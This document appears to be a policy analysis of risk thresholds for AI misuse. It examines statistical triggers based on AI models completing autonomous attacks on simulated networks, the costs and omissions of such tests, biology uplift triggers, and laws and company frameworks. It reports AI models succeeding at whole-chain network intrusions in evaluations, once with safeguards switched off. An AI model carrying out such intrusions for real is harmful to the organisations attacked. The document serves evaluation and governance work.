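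Anterola and colleagues propose that companies should strengthen safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. The test would use a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts chosen in advance. They prefer this threshold to one such as 5% because no model completed the attack before 2026, and because the difference between no complete attacks and some is harder to dispute.

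The requirement that the lower end of the confidence interval be above zero is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. It doesn't, because the lower end of the specified interval (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero whenever there is at least one success. With one success in ten attempts it is about 0.3%, so a single complete attack meets the requirement. Requiring the lower end to be above 5% would guard against luck, because a model would then need three successes in ten attempts.

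The opposite mistake is also likely, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time. With 29 attempts, the chance that all of them fail would drop below 5%. AISI puts a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so 29 attempts would cost about $2,500, which is very little for a company deciding whether to release a leading model.

### Why multiplying steps gave 0.084

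Anterola and colleagues also multiplied the step estimates they had borrowed from the small-company ransomware model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and got 0.084. They describe this as an estimate of the same quantity as the 0.60 and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

However, the two numbers measure different things. The borrowed estimates are baselines for human criminals who, without significant AI help, have to break into a small company, get past its defences and encrypt its systems. In The Last Ones, an AI system starts inside a network that nobody is defending and only has to steal data.

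A fairer comparison removes most of the gap. Dropping the steps for breaking in and encrypting systems raises the product from 0.084 to 0.17. Using the same ransomware model's values for saturated-level AI raises it to 0.29, within the interval of 0.26–0.88 for Mythos Preview. The lack of defenders, dependence between steps and chance could easily explain the remaining gap.

The hardest steps may also differ. In the ransomware model, AI helped most with getting in and running malicious code, while AI systems in The Last Ones struggled most with spreading between machines and copying the data out. Anterola and colleagues varied the estimates for those two steps within plausible ranges, and the product ranged from about 0.05 to 0.12.

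### Newer models and what simulated networks omit

The Last Ones is already too easy for the strongest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a harder network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but both newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

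| AI model | Complete attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Whole-chain tests can therefore go out of date almost as soon as they are ready. Once models always succeed, their success rates are the same, but they can still be compared on time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra costs less than half as much per attack, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make more than twice as many attempts.

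Anterola and colleagues expected to need higher thresholds. They suggested one for finding unknown software flaws without human help and another for complete attacks on well-defended targets. Zero Energy looks like a good basis for the second.

Neither network shows how often an attack would succeed against a real company. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. If a security team had an independent 10% chance of stopping the attack at each of the nine milestones, a success rate of 60% would fall to 23% (0.6 × 0.9⁹). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had no security team either, that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

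Some omissions lead the tests to underestimate attackers' chances of success. The AI works alone in them, whereas a skilled criminal could correct its mistakes, and a real attacker can look for a company with weaker defences. Also, the probability of success is the only factor in an estimate of expected harm that the tests can replace.

### Why biology has no equivalent test

Attacking a simulated network requires much the same actions as attacking a real one and harms nobody. But carrying out a complete biological attack chain would mean producing and releasing a dangerous agent. Researchers can instead run trials with harmless laboratory tasks, as Hong and colleagues did with novices, or ask experts to grade written plans, but neither method measures success across all six steps.

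Anterola and colleagues describe a trigger for biological risk that companies could use once experts have estimated AI's effect on each step of an attack. A Monte Carlo simulation would combine the estimates into a range for the uplift in the chance of success. The trigger would fire if the 90th percentile of that range exceeded a preset limit, such as 2, and the uplift was concentrated in acquisition, formulation and delivery.

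Using the 90th percentile makes the trigger cautious, because it fires if there is at least a 10% chance that AI more than doubles the probability of success. It also makes the result depend heavily on how uncertain the experts are, so companies would have a reason to prefer confident experts. For example, if the median estimate is an uplift of only 1.2, the trigger fires when the simulation gives a wide range with a 90th percentile of 2.3, but not when it gives a narrow range with a 90th percentile of 1.6.

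The suggested limit of 2 comes from Anthropic's trials, where it applied to participants' scores for written protocols, not their chance of success, so using it here needs separate justification. Restricting the trigger to the physical steps is also risky, because it would miss help with the knowledge steps, which can multiply the total risk on its own.

### Laws and company frameworks

The EU comes closest to requiring risk models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that companies can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice and giving the AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. The July 2025 version of the Code requires signatories to model systemic risks with state-of-the-art methods and estimate the probability and severity of harm. These estimates can be qualitative, so a rating such as "moderate" may be enough. For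 the main risks, companies must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, and may add risk estimates.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues take their $1 billion reference point from this definition, although they acknowledge that their own figure is an annual total made up mostly of small losses. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. It does not require them to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, and it sets no shared threshold.

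The companies' own frameworks differ in how much they need a risk model:

- **OpenAI** uses capabilities. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical cyber threshold, and responded with stronger protections against misuse, stricter isolation and monitoring of the model's full activity. It could do all this without estimating annual harm.
- **Google DeepMind** uses expected harm "at severe scale", which seems to require a risk estimate, but its September 2025 framework gives no number for "severe".
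- **Anthropic** dropped its undefined cyber category in February 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, while continuing to test for cyber skills. It also publishes the Risk Reports described earlier.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's High threshold, which led to new safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anthropic could still take precautions, though outsiders could not have predicted them from the policy.

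Few companies say how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all 12 companies it assessed below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain, so that companies can tell when they are approaching one.

### Using a risk estimate to choose a test score

Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a company decides how much risk is acceptable, uses a risk model to work out what capability would produce that much risk, and then bases most decisions on tests of that capability. They think limits on risk are more principled, but companies can measure capabilities more reliably than risk.

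The cyber calculation shows how this could work. Ransomware and data theft against large companies add $30 billion multiplied by the success rate. If $1 billion a year were the most that society would accept from these attacks, the limit on the success rate would be:

$1 billion / $30 billion ≈ 3.3%

At that rate, testers would need 89 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one complete attack. At $85 each, the attempts would cost about $7,600.

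Anterola and colleagues don't derive their threshold this way. They write that it would stand even if the harm figures changed, since it depends only on the move from no complete attacks to some. That protects the threshold from errors in the calculation, but the calculation then does little to justify it. The test itself doesn't show why the line should be at zero rather than at 3% or 30%.

The obvious objection is that the 3.3% limit is hardly better, because it also depends on assumed inputs. The limit would be 17% with the low baseline of $100 billion and 1.7% with the high baseline of $1 trillion. Halving the assumed number of extra attempts would double the limit. A company that wanted to release a model could therefore choose inputs that allowed the release.

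This is a good reason not to let a company's own risk estimate overrule a test result. It is a weaker reason to do without estimates, because any test threshold also implies a judgement about harm, and others can at least challenge that judgement when the calculation is written down. Estimates can also be precise enough for some decisions. The target for attackers' effective access is 1.5% with the central baseline and about 7% with the lowest one, while the assumed level with ordinary safety filters is around 58%. The filters would miss either target by a wide margin unless the other assumptions are badly wrong.

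Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 sets a maximum probability or a maximum expected harm.
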